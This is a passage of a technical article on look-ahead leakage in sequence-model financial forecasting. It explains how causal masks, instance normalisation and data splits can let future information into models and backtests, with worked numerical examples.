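# Look-ahead leakage in sequence models for financial forecasting: causal masks, time-ordered splits and contaminated backtests

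## Forecasting prices with sequence models, and what counts as seeing the future

Look-ahead leakage, which finance researchers more often call look-ahead bias, occurs when making or scoring a forecast uses information that was not yet available at the time the forecast is supposed to have been made. It is mainly a problem in backtests, which simulate what a model or trading rule would have done on past data. A backtest of forecasts for March 2015 runs years later, on a computer that also holds the prices for April 2015, and one careless line of code can let those prices into the March forecast. The backtest then shows a level of skill that nobody could have had at the time.

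Sequence models are programs, usually neural networks, that take an ordered series of past values and estimate a later one. Investors and researchers use them to predict the returns of shares and other assets, and judge them largely by backtests.

### The task

Forecasters usually predict a share's returns (the proportional change from one price to another) rather than its daily closing price. Chang and Lyu (2026), in *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, explain that prices drift over the years to levels absent from the training data, while returns keep roughly the same average and spread and can be compared between companies. Price charts also make bad models look good. Stock prices come close to a random walk, a series in which every step is pure chance. On a random walk, no method can beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Yet a plot of the naive forecast follows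 the true curve one step late and looks excellent, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

The forecast origin, written t, is the moment at which the forecaster supposedly makes the forecast. The lookback window is the stretch of past values that goes into the model for that one forecast, and the horizon, h, is how far past the origin the predicted outcome lies. The outcome itself is the label. In the reference set-up of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, the LSTM and Transformer models use a lookback window of 60 trading days, the horizon is 5 or 20 days, and the forecaster produces a score for each share after the market closes on day t. The earliest possible purchase is at the next morning's opening price, so the label starts there:

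$$y_{t} = \log\frac{O_{t+1+h}}{O_{t+1}}$$

where O is the opening price. For small changes this logarithm is nearly the percentage return. With h = 20, nobody can compute the label until 21 trading days after the origin.

Training examples come from sliding the window along the series. The first example pairs days 1 to 60 with the outcome that followed, and the second does the same for days 2 to 61, so 1,000 days of history yield 940 examples at a horizon of one day. Many researchers also pool examples from different shares. Chang and Lyu fit a single network to examples from 50 companies, with nothing in the input to identify the company.

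Most price forecasting with sequence models uses one of four families of model. A recurrent network goes through the window one day at a time and carries a running summary forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a widely used kind that has gates to control what the summary keeps. A causal convolution slides a short filter along the series and combines only present and past values. *StockBot 2.0* (2026) explains that spacing the filter's inputs further apart (dilation) lets such a network reach as far back as a Transformer with fewer parameters. A Transformer uses attention, which weighs every position in the window by its relevance to every other. A pretrained model, or time-series foundation model, is usually a Transformer that its developers have trained on a large collection of series and that other people then apply to new ones with little or no further training.

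Researchers still disagree about which model family forecasts returns best. In Chang and Lyu's comparison, an automated search found recurrent networks with 66 weights that outperformed Transformers with as many as 817,153 parameters.

### What was available at t

The information set at time t is everything a forecaster could have read by t. A figure belongs to it only if its availability date, the date when somebody could first read it, is no later than t. Databases often file figures by the period they describe instead.

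Companies publish quarterly earnings some time after the quarter ends. Apple (2026) earned 2.02 dollars per diluted share in the quarter that ended on 27 June 2026, and published the number on 30 July, 33 days later. A table of fundamentals may well list it in the row for 27 June. If a researcher joins that table to daily prices by date, a forecast made on 10 July uses an earnings figure that the market did not have for another 20 days. The price reaction to the announcement falls inside the forecast horizon, so the model is trained to predict that reaction from the announced figure. The New Zealand edition of the same release is dated 31 July, so an availability date also needs a time of day and a time zone.

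Where a database lacks publication dates, a researcher can wait out the legal deadline. The US securities regulator, the SEC, gives larger companies 40 days after the end of a quarter to file a quarterly report and the smallest ones 45; annual reports may take between 60 and 90 days, again depending on size. A uniform 45-day lag would hold Apple's June figure back until 11 August. That throws away twelve days in which the number was public, which costs some accuracy but leaks nothing. (Companies and statistical offices also revise figures after publication, which is a separate trap.)

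*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) turns the distinction into an exact criterion. Each piece of data has a value and a stamp that records when the value became knowable, and a decision at time t may use it only if the stamp is no later than t. A pipeline is free of look-ahead if altering data stamped later than a decision would never change that decision. The criterion doesn't depend on profit or accuracy, so a forecast that uses later data is leaky even if those data make it worse.

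### Three routes: inputs, parameters and scoring

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, write a forecast in a form that makes it easier to see where later information can get in:

$$\hat{y}_{t,h}(\tau) = f_{\theta_\tau}(X_{\le t};\,h), \qquad \theta_\tau = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\le \tau})$$

The left-hand side is the forecast made at time t for horizon h. The model f, with parameters θ, computes it from X, the inputs available up to t. Training sets θ by minimising a loss, a measure of error, on the data D, which end at the training cutoff τ. A pipeline can leak future data through either the inputs or the parameters, so both t and τ need checking. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data through 2015 that forecasts January 2010 from returns observed through December 2009. The inputs contain no future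 data, but the parameters were fitted to data that include the six years after the forecast was made.

The most familiar leaks come through the inputs, such as the unpublished earnings figure or a moving average centred on day t, which includes days after t. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics of the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so people who work from nine to five can't get the forecast until the day it predicts has already begun.

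The parameters contain future information whenever τ lies after t. This applies to the network's weights and to any other quantity estimated from data. Practitioners usually rescale the data before training by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If they compute these from the full sample of 2005 to 2024, the turbulence of 2008 has some influence on a forecast for 2007. Tuning causes the same problem less visibly, because a researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that did best in the test year has fitted the choice of setting to that year. Leaving the target series out of the training data does not prevent leakage either, since a financial crisis moves many markets at once, and later data from one of them carry information about the others. Chen and colleagues call this indirect exposure.

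Scoring is harder to think about because the label lies after t by definition, so a score has to use the future. Leakage occurs here when the backtest counts a trade that nobody could have made, or when later outcomes determine which forecasts are scored. Zhang and colleagues deliberately simulate an impossible trade, in which the model uses day t's high, low, closing price and volume to buy at day t's opening price, hours before any of those numbers existed.

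The choice of assets can leak future information in a similar way. Chang and Lyu drew 200 shares from the current members of the S&P 500 index, requiring a current market value of between 2 and 50 billion dollars and at least 20 years of unbroken trading. They then trained on data from 2004 onwards and tested on 2022 to 2024. A company that collapsed in 2010 cannot appear in such a sample, though an investor in 2004 could not have known to exclude it. Chang and Lyu acknowledge this survivorship bias and ask readers to use the returns only to compare the models, which all faced the same 200 shares. That seems right, though a bias common to all the models need not help them equally.

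### Measures of success

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

and most forecasting models minimise it, or something close to it, in training. For returns it is a blunt instrument, since nearly all of the error is noise that no model could remove. In Chang and Lyu's test on 2022, one design of network had an MSE of 0.0004633 and gained 12.7% after trading costs. Another design, fed the same 50 shares in a different arrangement, had an MSE only 2.3% higher and lost 28.5%.

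Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the sign of the return right. Coin-flipping scores about 50%.

The rank information coefficient, or rank IC, measures how well a model orders assets by return, regardless of the size of its forecasts. On each date, the evaluator ranks the assets by predicted return and by realised return, computes the correlation between the two rankings, and then averages the correlations over all dates. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Real values are very close to 0. Chang and Lyu's better network had a rank IC of 0.003 in 2022 and 0.0195 in 2023. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* (Garcia and Remy, 2026) uses artificial data to imitate noisy conditions, including cases in which even the best possible forecast had a correlation of only 0.02 or 0.05 with the outcome.

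The Sharpe ratio measures a trading strategy built on the forecasts by dividing its average return in excess of a risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. CFA Institute's *Sharpe ratio and the information ratio* distinguishes an expected version from the historical one that backtests use. Analysts annualize a daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year. A strategy with an average excess return of 0.05% a day and a standard deviation of 1% has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Conventions vary a little. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, subtract trading costs but no risk-free rate.

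The same model can do badly on some of these measures and well on others. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025), the decision-tree model CatBoost was tested on US shares. Its squared error was slightly worse than that of a simple benchmark, and its directional accuracy was around 51%. Yet a portfolio that bought the shares it ranked highest and bet against those it ranked lowest, with new positions every day, had a Sharpe ratio between 5.7 and 6.7 before trading costs. Those costs matter a great deal when a portfolio turns over daily. Under the paper's harshest cost assumption, 40 basis points (0.4%), every strategy in its cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

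### Why a small leak is a large error

How can 51% accuracy produce such a ratio? The explanation is a rule of thumb due to Richard Grinold, the fundamental law of active management, which *Quant 4.0* (2023) states as

$$\mathrm{IR} = \mathrm{IC} \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}$$

Here IC is the correlation between predicted and realised returns, and breadth is the number of independent investment decisions in a year. IR, the information ratio, is a Sharpe ratio measured against a chosen benchmark. According to *Exploring Classic Quantitative Strategies* (2022), the main difference is that the Sharpe ratio uses a risk-free return as its benchmark. For a strategy measured that way, the rule becomes Sharpe ≈ IC × √(independent decisions a year).

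A model that ranks 50 shares once a week makes 2,600 bets a year, and the square root of 2,600 is about 51. An IC of 0.02 then gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, and an IC of 0.03 gives about 1.5. The same guide to classic strategies describes an information ratio of 1.00 over a long period as rare. A leak that adds 0.01 to the IC is therefore enough to make a very good strategy look extraordinary, or to give a worthless one a respectable ratio of 0.5. The leak would hardly change the squared error, because a correlation of 0.02 accounts for 0.04% of the variation in returns and a correlation of 0.03 for 0.09%.

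The rule assumes that the bets are independent, but in practice they never quite are. Shares rise and fall together, so 50 positions may amount to far fewer independent bets, and *How many independent bets are there?* objects to the common habit of counting positions for this reason. *Quant 4.0* notes that loosening the trading threshold to add bets also brings in weaker signals, which lowers the IC. *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management* (2006) adapts the equations to correlated shares while keeping their basic form.

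A further correction deals with an IC that changes over time. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) gives the version by Ding and Martin:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{V^2 + (1-\mu^2-V^2)/N}}$$

with μ the average IC, V its standard deviation and N the number of assets. If V is 0.1 in the example of 50 shares a week, the annual ratios come out at about 0.84 for an average IC of 0.02 and 1.25 for 0.03, assuming independent weeks. Both are lower than the simple rule gives, but the leak still inflates the result by half.

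Leakage that adds 0.01 to IC looks just like modest skill, so researchers try to prevent it in advance with two standard safeguards. A causal mask stops each position in an attention layer's window from using information from later positions. With a time-ordered split, researchers train the model on earlier dates and test it on later ones, often leaving a gap so that training labels do not extend into the test period.

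## What a causal mask guarantees, and how normalisation inside the model gets round it

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every position in the lookback window: a query, a key and a value. With daily data, each position is a day. The match between day i's query and day j's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each day's value goes into the new representation of day i. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer and blocked attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) writes the same rule as an extra matrix M inside the formula:

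$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i\end{cases}$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per day, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Every weight is positive except that of a masked day, which is exactly zero because its score is minus infinity and e to the power of minus infinity is zero.

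Take a window of four days and the row of scores that belongs to day 2:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Weight without the mask | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Weight with the mask | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the values are the four days' returns: +1%, −2%, +3% and 0%. Without the mask, the layer's output for day 2 is +1.68%, and nearly all of it comes from day 3. If the share had fallen by 3% on day 3, the output would have been −1.77%. This assumes the scores stay the same, though in a real layer they would change too. With the mask, the output is −0.13% in both cases.

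The mask has to set future scores to minus infinity before the softmax. If a programmer instead zeroes the future weights afterwards, days 1 and 2 keep their weights of 0.21 and 0.13. Those weights are small only because day 3 had a high score, so day 3 still affects the output. Multiplying the future scores by zero doesn't work either, because the softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight. Days 3 and 4 would together get 31% of the total.

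### Forecasting from every position at once

A model that makes one forecast from the end of each window does not need a mask, because the window contains nothing later than the forecast origin. Developers get far more training from each window by forecasting from every position in it. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained model from Salesforce that cuts each series into patches, short runs of consecutive observations that each occupy one position. A series of T patches yields T − 1 forecasts, each of the next patch. The previous version hid about 15% of the patches and computed its loss only on those.

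Graf, Ortner and colleagues (2026), in *FlowState*, train an IBM model on windows of 4,096 time steps and get 4,076 forecasts from each, every one based on a slightly longer history than the one before. When they trained a small version on only the last forecast in each window, its error on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, rose from 0.725 to 0.774. The error is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) relative to a simple seasonal forecast, and lower is better. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Kronos*, use next-step training for a model that forecasts candlestick records, which give the open, high, low and closing price and the trading volume for each interval. They trained it on more than 12 billion of these records from 45 exchanges.

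This efficiency creates a risk of leakage, because the target for day 2 is day 3's value, which is also the next input in the same window. Without a mask, training would soon produce weights that copy the next value into the forecast. The loss would fall almost to zero, but the model would have nothing to copy at a real forecast origin, where the next value doesn't exist yet. With the mask, each of the T − 1 exercises is a genuine forecast.

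### Why the guarantee survives many layers

A masked layer keeps day 3 out of day 2's new representation. According to *StableMask* (2024), day 3 also stays out through all of a Transformer's layers if position n in each layer receives information only from positions up to n in the layer below.

The rest follows one layer at a time. In the output of layer 1, position t depends on inputs 1 to t. Layer 2 computes its own position t from positions 1 to t of layer 1, and since none of those depends on an input later than t, neither does the result. The same step applies to layer 3 and to every layer above it. The feed-forward network inside each Transformer block can't spoil this, because it works on each position separately. For the output ŷ at position t and the input x at position s,

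$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}_t}{\partial x_s}=0\qquad\text{for all } s>t$$

Changing a later input does not change the output. This is Fonseca's criterion from the previous section, applied to positions instead of the times at which data became knowable.

The guarantee fails if even one layer lets a day's representation depend on later days. If a programmer forgets the mask in layer 1 and applies it correctly in layers 2 to 12, day 2's representation already contains information from day 3 when it reaches layer 2, and the later masks can't remove it. The same condition applies to any processing before the masked layers. In Kronos, a separate Transformer first converts the candlestick records into tokens (codes from a fixed vocabulary), and the masked model works on the tokens. The guarantee covers the prices themselves only if the token for day s doesn't depend on prices after day s.

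### Recurrent networks, convolutions and unmasked attention

Attention needs a mask because it connects every position to every other. A recurrent network that runs only forward in time doesn't need one. It computes its hidden state, or running summary, at t from the state at t − 1 and the input at t, so the state depends on nothing later. FlowState, a state-space model, has the same property for the same reason. A bidirectional recurrent network loses this property because it also runs from the end of the window back to the beginning and combines the two passes.

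A causal filter of width three combines days t − 2, t − 1 and t, whereas a filter of the same width centred on t combines days t − 1, t and t + 1. A stack of causal filters remains causal, but each added layer of centred filters reaches further into the future.

None of this matters if the model forecasts only from the end of the window. Suppose a 60-day window ends on day t and the label starts on day t + 1. Unmasked attention or a bidirectional network lets the representation of the window's tenth day depend on its fiftieth, but this is legitimate because the data from both days were already available on day t.

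In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained masked and unmasked Transformers of similar size on the same mixture of data. The best unmasked model made smaller errors on GIFT-Eval than the best masked one, but took about eight times as much computation to train. Yehya and colleagues note that the two families also differ in their normalisation and output layers, so attention may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

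In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) applies unmasked attention across shares instead of days. Every half hour from 10:00 New York time, the model attends across up to 1,000 US shares, each described by 572 features computed from past prices and volumes. Chalvatzis imposes no causal order on the shares because all their features belong to the same information set at time t.

### What the mask cannot check

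fynance's *Transformer*, a component of a Python library for finance, has a lower-triangular mask, and its documentation describes the model as "strictly causal (no lookahead)". That is accurate for the rows of the array that a user passes in. Whether a row contains only information from its own date and earlier is a separate matter, because a mask depends on position numbers alone.

A five-day moving average centred on day s puts the prices of days s + 1 and s + 2 into row s, and the mask lets the output at day s use that row. The mask would also let the model use Apple's June-quarter earnings before their publication if they were stored in the row for the last day of the quarter, and it would not block inputs scaled with full-sample statistics.

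A causal mask also doesn't ensure that targets are aligned correctly with inputs. fynance's training function takes inputs and targets as separate arrays, and the user has to line them up. The mask allows position t to use its own input, so the target must lie at least one step later. Vaswani and colleagues shift their sequences by one position for this reason. Without the shift, the model learns to return the number it has just received.

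A partial overlap between input and label is harder to notice than a complete one, which produces a suspiciously perfect score. Suppose the label should be the return over days t + 1 to t + 20 but, because of an indexing error, covers days t to t + 19. One of the 20 daily returns is then already in the input. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, that return has a correlation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the label. By using that return, a model with no forecasting skill would have an IC about ten times the 0.02 of a respectable strategy. At a horizon of five days, the correlation would be about 0.45.

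Trading hours cause a similar problem when a model attends across several countries. New York closes roughly fourteen hours after Tokyo, but most databases file the two closing prices under the same date. A mask over dates therefore lets the model use New York's close when it processes the Tokyo row for the same day. Whether this is a leak depends on the forecast origin. For a forecast made at the Tokyo close, New York's close is still in the future, and it helps predict Japanese shares, which often react to American trading overnight. For a forecast made just before Tokyo opens the next morning, the price has been public for some hours and the model may use it. Chalvatzis avoids the problem because all the shares trade in one country and all the features refer to the same minute.

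A researcher with a global panel could build the mask from times instead of row numbers:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_j\le t_i\\ -\infty & \text{if } a_j>t_i\end{cases}$$

Here a_j is the availability time of entry j and t_i is the forecast origin for entry i, both in a single time zone. Using these times in the mask accounts for the time difference between markets such as New York and Tokyo. The mask is reliable only if the recorded availability times are accurate, and it cannot remove later data already included in a value.

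### Normalising a window by its own future

So far the future has come in through mistakes in preparing the data. It can also come in through a standard component of the model. One share trades at 20 dollars and another at 400, and a network trained on both needs them on a common scale. Instance normalisation provides one by subtracting a window's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. The usual version is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022. It applies the opposite operation to the model's output, so that the forecast comes out in dollars again. *FreDN* (2025) sets out the steps, which for a lookback window of L days are

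$$\mu_t=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}x_{t-i+1},\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}(x_{t-i+1}-\mu_t)^2$$

$$\tilde{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \hat{y}=\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\epsilon}\;\frac{\tilde{y}-\beta}{\gamma}+\mu_t$$

where x̃ is the normalised input, ỹ the model's raw output and ŷ the finished forecast. Training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Many developers leave γ and β out. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) reports that instance normalisation is not the best choice for every task, and that models do better with a loss measured on the normalised scale than on the original one.) Both statistics come from days up to t, and the model forecasts days after t. Used like this, RevIN leaks nothing.

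Combining RevIN with forecasting from every position leaks future prices into the inputs. If a window holds the prices 100, 102, 104 and 114, their mean is 105 and the deviations are −5, −3, −1 and +9. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so a model that has received the first three can forecast the fourth without any insight into markets. The attention mask is working correctly, but day 4's price affects the first three inputs through the mean, before they reach the first attention layer.

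Dividing by the standard deviation leaks more information. The standard deviation here is about 5.39, so the normalised values are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. Normalised values always add up to zero, and their squares always add up to the number of values, four in this case. From these two totals, a model could work out after day 2 that the remaining values are −0.19 and +1.67, though not in which order.

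In FlowState, Graf and colleagues object to RevIN because it leaks information about later values. RevIN gives the whole window a mean of zero, so if the normalised values up to t average less than zero, the model learns to predict positive values after t.

For daily returns it is possible to calculate how much this is worth. Suppose returns are pure noise, and the window of T days has an average return r̄. The zero-sum rule says that the remaining deviations must cancel those so far, so the best guess for tomorrow spreads the required amount evenly over the T − t days that are left. Undoing the normalisation then gives

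$$\hat{r}_{t+1}=\bar{r}-\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(r_i-\bar{r})=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}r_i$$

The forecast is the average of the returns still to come in the window. Although the series itself is unpredictable, the forecast's correlation with the next day's return is 1/√(T − t) on day t of a T-day window. In a 60-day window, the correlation is 0.14 on day 10, 0.18 on day 30, 0.32 on day 50 and 1 on day 59, with an average of about 0.24.

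### Normalisation layers deeper in the network

RevIN sits at the entrance to a model, but many networks also normalise between their layers. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, derives a test for whether such a layer connects different positions. Let z be the layer's output, and let n be the number of values from which it computes its mean and its standard deviation σ. Then

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left[\delta_{ts}-\frac{1+\hat{x}_t\hat{x}_s}{n}\right]$$

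where x̂ denotes a normalised value and δ is 1 if t = s and 0 otherwise. For a later day s the expression is generally not zero, so the output at t depends on the future. The individual effects are small. In the four-price example, raising day 4's price from 114 to 115 lowers day 3's normalised value by 0.03. With thousands of positions each effect is far smaller still, and a programmer who changes one future input at a time may take it for rounding error. Tian shows that the effects of all the other positions nevertheless add up to exactly the size of the position's effect on itself, with the opposite sign.

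It follows that the definition of a layer is enough to tell whether it leaks.

| Normalisation layer | Source of its statistics at test time | Do later positions affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | The whole length of the window | Yes |
| Group normalisation | Groups of channels over the whole length | Yes |
| Layer normalisation, as Transformers use it | One position's own features | No |
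| Batch normalisation | Fixed averages saved from training | No |
| Cumulative layer normalisation | Positions up to t | No |

Batch normalisation preserves causality only if the programmer switches the network to evaluation mode. In training mode, the layer computes its statistics from the current batch over the whole sequence, so each output depends on later time steps. Group normalisation also computes its statistics over the whole sequence, so a convolutional network that uses it is not causal, even if every filter is.

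Tian also measured how much information passes through this route. A small network had to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 positions in an artificial sequence, where the same label usually continued for many positions. The network's filters covered nine positions. The best possible accuracy was about 0.548 using nine positions and 0.976 using the full sequence. With normalisation along the sequence, the network reached 0.967.

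The advantage shrank when labels switched often, and little of it remained at about ten switches per sequence. The route could still matter for daily returns, even though they change sign often, because a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, which is modest in a labelling task, is enormous for returns.

Layers similar to those in Tian's artificial experiments also exist in published models. Tian read the released code of thirteen models from fields such as genomics and speech processing and found two that normalise along the sequence at test time. One further model, S4, does so or not depending on a single configuration option.

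### Prefix and causal normalisation

The obvious remedy is to normalise afresh for every forecast, using only the history before it. That is correct but slow. Each new origin has a new mean and standard deviation, which change every earlier input, so the model has to process the whole history again. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, conclude that ordinary normalisation is incompatible with efficient training from every position, unless developers accept the leak or change where the statistics come from. They distinguish three methods, which differ only in the stretch of data behind the mean (the standard deviation uses the same stretch). For a window of T values, value i has the mean

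$$\mu_i^{\text{full}}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}x_j,\qquad \mu_i^{\text{prefix}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}x_j,\qquad \mu_i^{\text{causal}}=\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}x_j$$

For the four prices, with a prefix of k = 2, the normalised values are:

| | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | −0.93 | −0.56 | −0.19 | +1.67 |
| Prefix (first two days) | −1 | +1 | +3 | +13 |
| Causal | 0 | +1 | +1.22 | +1.67 |

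Prefix normalisation fixes the scale on an opening stretch of the window and trains only on forecasts of what follows. Forecasts within the prefix are excluded because the deviations there still add up to zero. Liu and colleagues use the first 30% of each series in Moirai 2.0, and Vilhes and colleagues use the first eight patches. If the series moves away from its opening level, the later inputs become very large, as the last column of the table shows. To avoid training on such values, Liu and colleagues discard series whose last 70% differs too much from the first 30%. This puts no future data into a forecast, but with share prices it would tend to remove crashes and booms from the training set, and a model trained without crashes may handle them badly.

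Causal normalisation updates its statistics as it moves through the series. In FlowState, Graf and colleagues do this at every time step, and they change the formula slightly so that it measures each value's deviation from the running mean at that value's own date. *This Time is Different* (2025) describes Toto, a masked model that normalises causally in patches of 64 time steps. Yehya and colleagues adopt this method for their own masked model. They rescale patch i with statistics that include patch i itself, which is safe because the model uses patch i to forecast patch i + 1. They then use the same statistics to convert the forecast back to the original scale.

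Causal normalisation distorts the series, however. The prices 100, 102 and 104 rise in a straight line, but their causal values 0, 1 and 1.22 appear to level off. The scale changes at every step, and the model has to learn to adjust for that.

### What the leak does to forecasts

Vilhes and colleagues tested the three methods in otherwise identical Transformers, each with about 300 million parameters, a causal mask and patches of 32 observations. They trained each model on about 715 million patches of real and artificial series. They ran every method with and without an inverse hyperbolic sine transformation, which compresses extreme values much as a logarithm does. They compared the resulting six models on about 115,000 test series, with different lengths of history and horizons from 32 to 512 steps.

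The two models with full-window statistics reached the lowest training loss, as expected if they were using the leaked information, but their forecasts were not systematically better. Across all the test data, causal normalisation with the transformation and prefix normalisation without it worked best. With 1,024 observations of history, the causal version was clearly ahead, with an average rank between 1.3 and 1.9 among the six models, depending on the error measure. When Vilhes and colleagues compared the models pair by pair across all the datasets, the full-window versions were among the weakest.

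The pattern has exceptions. On GIFT-Eval, which was held out from training, the full-window models had the smallest absolute and squared errors for histories shorter than 1,024 observations. Causal normalisation did comparatively badly with only 64 observations, and its scaled errors on GIFT-Eval became very large at some long horizons. A model without normalisation made the worst forecasts, so leaky scaling is evidently less harmful than no scaling.

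The low training loss doesn't prove that the models used the zero-sum rule, either. Full-window statistics also produce smoother inputs with a steady scale, and that alone might make training easier. Graf and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the normalisation in their model. Replacing causal RevIN with ordinary RevIN raised their small model's MASE from 0.725 to 0.738. The increase is only 1.8%, but it is many times larger than the standard deviation across training runs with different random seeds, which was 0.0007.

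Both experiments measure forecasts of general time series. The real series that Vilhes and colleagues trained on include electricity load, weather and industrial sensor readings, whose strong daily and seasonal patterns give a model plenty to learn besides the shortcut. Returns have almost no pattern, so the shortcut would probably make up more of what a model learns from them and could well do more damage, though neither experiment tested this.

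### When the test score is wrong too

Whether the leak also inflates a test result depends on which forecasts the researcher scores. Vilhes and colleagues scored only forecasts that start where the known history ends, and calculated the statistics for the full-window models from that history, so nothing from the future entered the test. The shortcut is also useless in this test, because the deviations in the history always add up to exactly zero, whatever the next value is. The model has wasted some of its training on a rule that no longer helps, and the test score reflects that.

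The result is different if a researcher reuses the training code to compute the test loss. That code normalises each window as a whole and then scores every position in it, so the shortcut lowers the test loss just as it lowered the training loss. By the calculation above, a 60-day window of pure noise would show an average correlation of about 0.24 between forecasts and returns. The usual comparison of training and test losses wouldn't reveal the leak, since both would be low. A researcher may also publish a leak-free final test but choose between models using a validation loss computed with the training code. In the experiment by Vilhes and colleagues, choosing by training loss would have favoured the full-window versions, and choosing by such a validation loss could easily have done so too.

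A worse version occurs when a researcher normalises the lookback window and the horizon together and then separates them. Suppose the window contains 60 days of log returns and the horizon another 20. The 20 normalised outcomes must add up to minus the total of the 60 normalised inputs, so the model can compute the outcomes' total from the inputs. Converting that total back to the original scale gives the exact 20-day return. Scoring only the forecast from the end of the window doesn't prevent this.

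Unmasked models need particular care on this point. Many of them receive the horizon as a row of blank positions in the same window as the history, and during training the true values exist behind the blanks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes a model that computes the mean and standard deviation over visible time points only, to prevent leakage from the hidden targets. Yehya and colleagues adopt the rule and write it with an indicator m that is 1 for a visible observation and 0 for a hidden one:

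$$\mu=\frac{\sum_t m_t x_t}{\sum_t m_t},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t m_t(x_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t m_t}}$$

In the example with 60 visible days and a 20-day horizon, m is 0 throughout the horizon, so the deviations of the visible days sum to zero whatever the values in the horizon are.

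## Time-ordered splits and experiments on overlapping data

Masks and normalisation affect what a model reads inside one window. Researchers also have to choose which windows to train on and which to test on. They usually split the data in time order, and most set aside a validation period between the training and test dates. They use this period to choose settings that the model doesn't learn in training, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. With daily data for 2005 to 2024, one might train on 2005 to 2017, choose settings on 2018 to 2020 and test once on 2021 to 2024.

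When a dataset pools many shares, the training and test sets must be split at the same calendar date for every share. Suppose a researcher instead trains on the first 80% of each share's history. The training data would end with 2013 for a company listed from 1990 to 2019, and with 2021 for one listed from 2010 to 2024. The second company's training data would then cover all six of the first company's test years, and the two shares probably had many good and bad months in common. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same danger in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose series are not aligned in time.

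### Walk-forward tests

A single test period may be unusually calm or turbulent, so a walk-forward test uses several. The researcher trains on the data up to some date, forecasts the next block, adds that block to the training data, retrains, and continues to the end of the sample. An expanding window keeps all the old data. A rolling window drops the oldest data as new data arrive, which leaves fewer training examples but may suit a changing market. Because training neural networks takes a lot of compute, many researchers retrain only occasionally and feed new prices to the existing model in between. This causes no leakage, because the model's parameters still depend only on data from before each forecast.

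Hong, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Index Tracking via Learning to Predict Market Sensitivities*, trained new models every 21 trading days to predict how strongly Korean shares react to the market index. For a portfolio formed at the close of day t, they used only data up to day t − 1, because an investor could not get day t's figures in time. They also fitted the input scaling on the training data alone.

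The early models in a walk-forward test have little data to learn from. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no other time-ordered scheme can avoid this. Let α be the smallest training set as a share of the sample, and β the share of the sample that serves as test data. If the tests cover a share β, the first test day comes no later than 1 − β of the way through the sample, and only the days before it can train the model that forecasts it. Therefore

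$$\alpha+\beta\le 1$$

With 20 years of data and a test on each of the last ten, the first model trains on ten years and the last on 19, for an average of 14.5. Li notes that comparisons on small training sets favour simple models, because complex ones need more data to reach their best performance.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation avoids the limit. The researcher divides the sample into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Each model trains on 80% of the data, and every day is a test day. But nearly all the models train partly on data from after their test days.

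### What may cross the boundary

Suppose the first test forecast is made after the close on 4 January 2021, with a lookback window of 60 trading days and a label that covers the next 20. The window starts on 8 October 2020, before the test period. This is harmless because those prices were public by January, and a live model would have read the same ones. A researcher who instead starts the first window on the first test day loses 59 test forecasts for no benefit.

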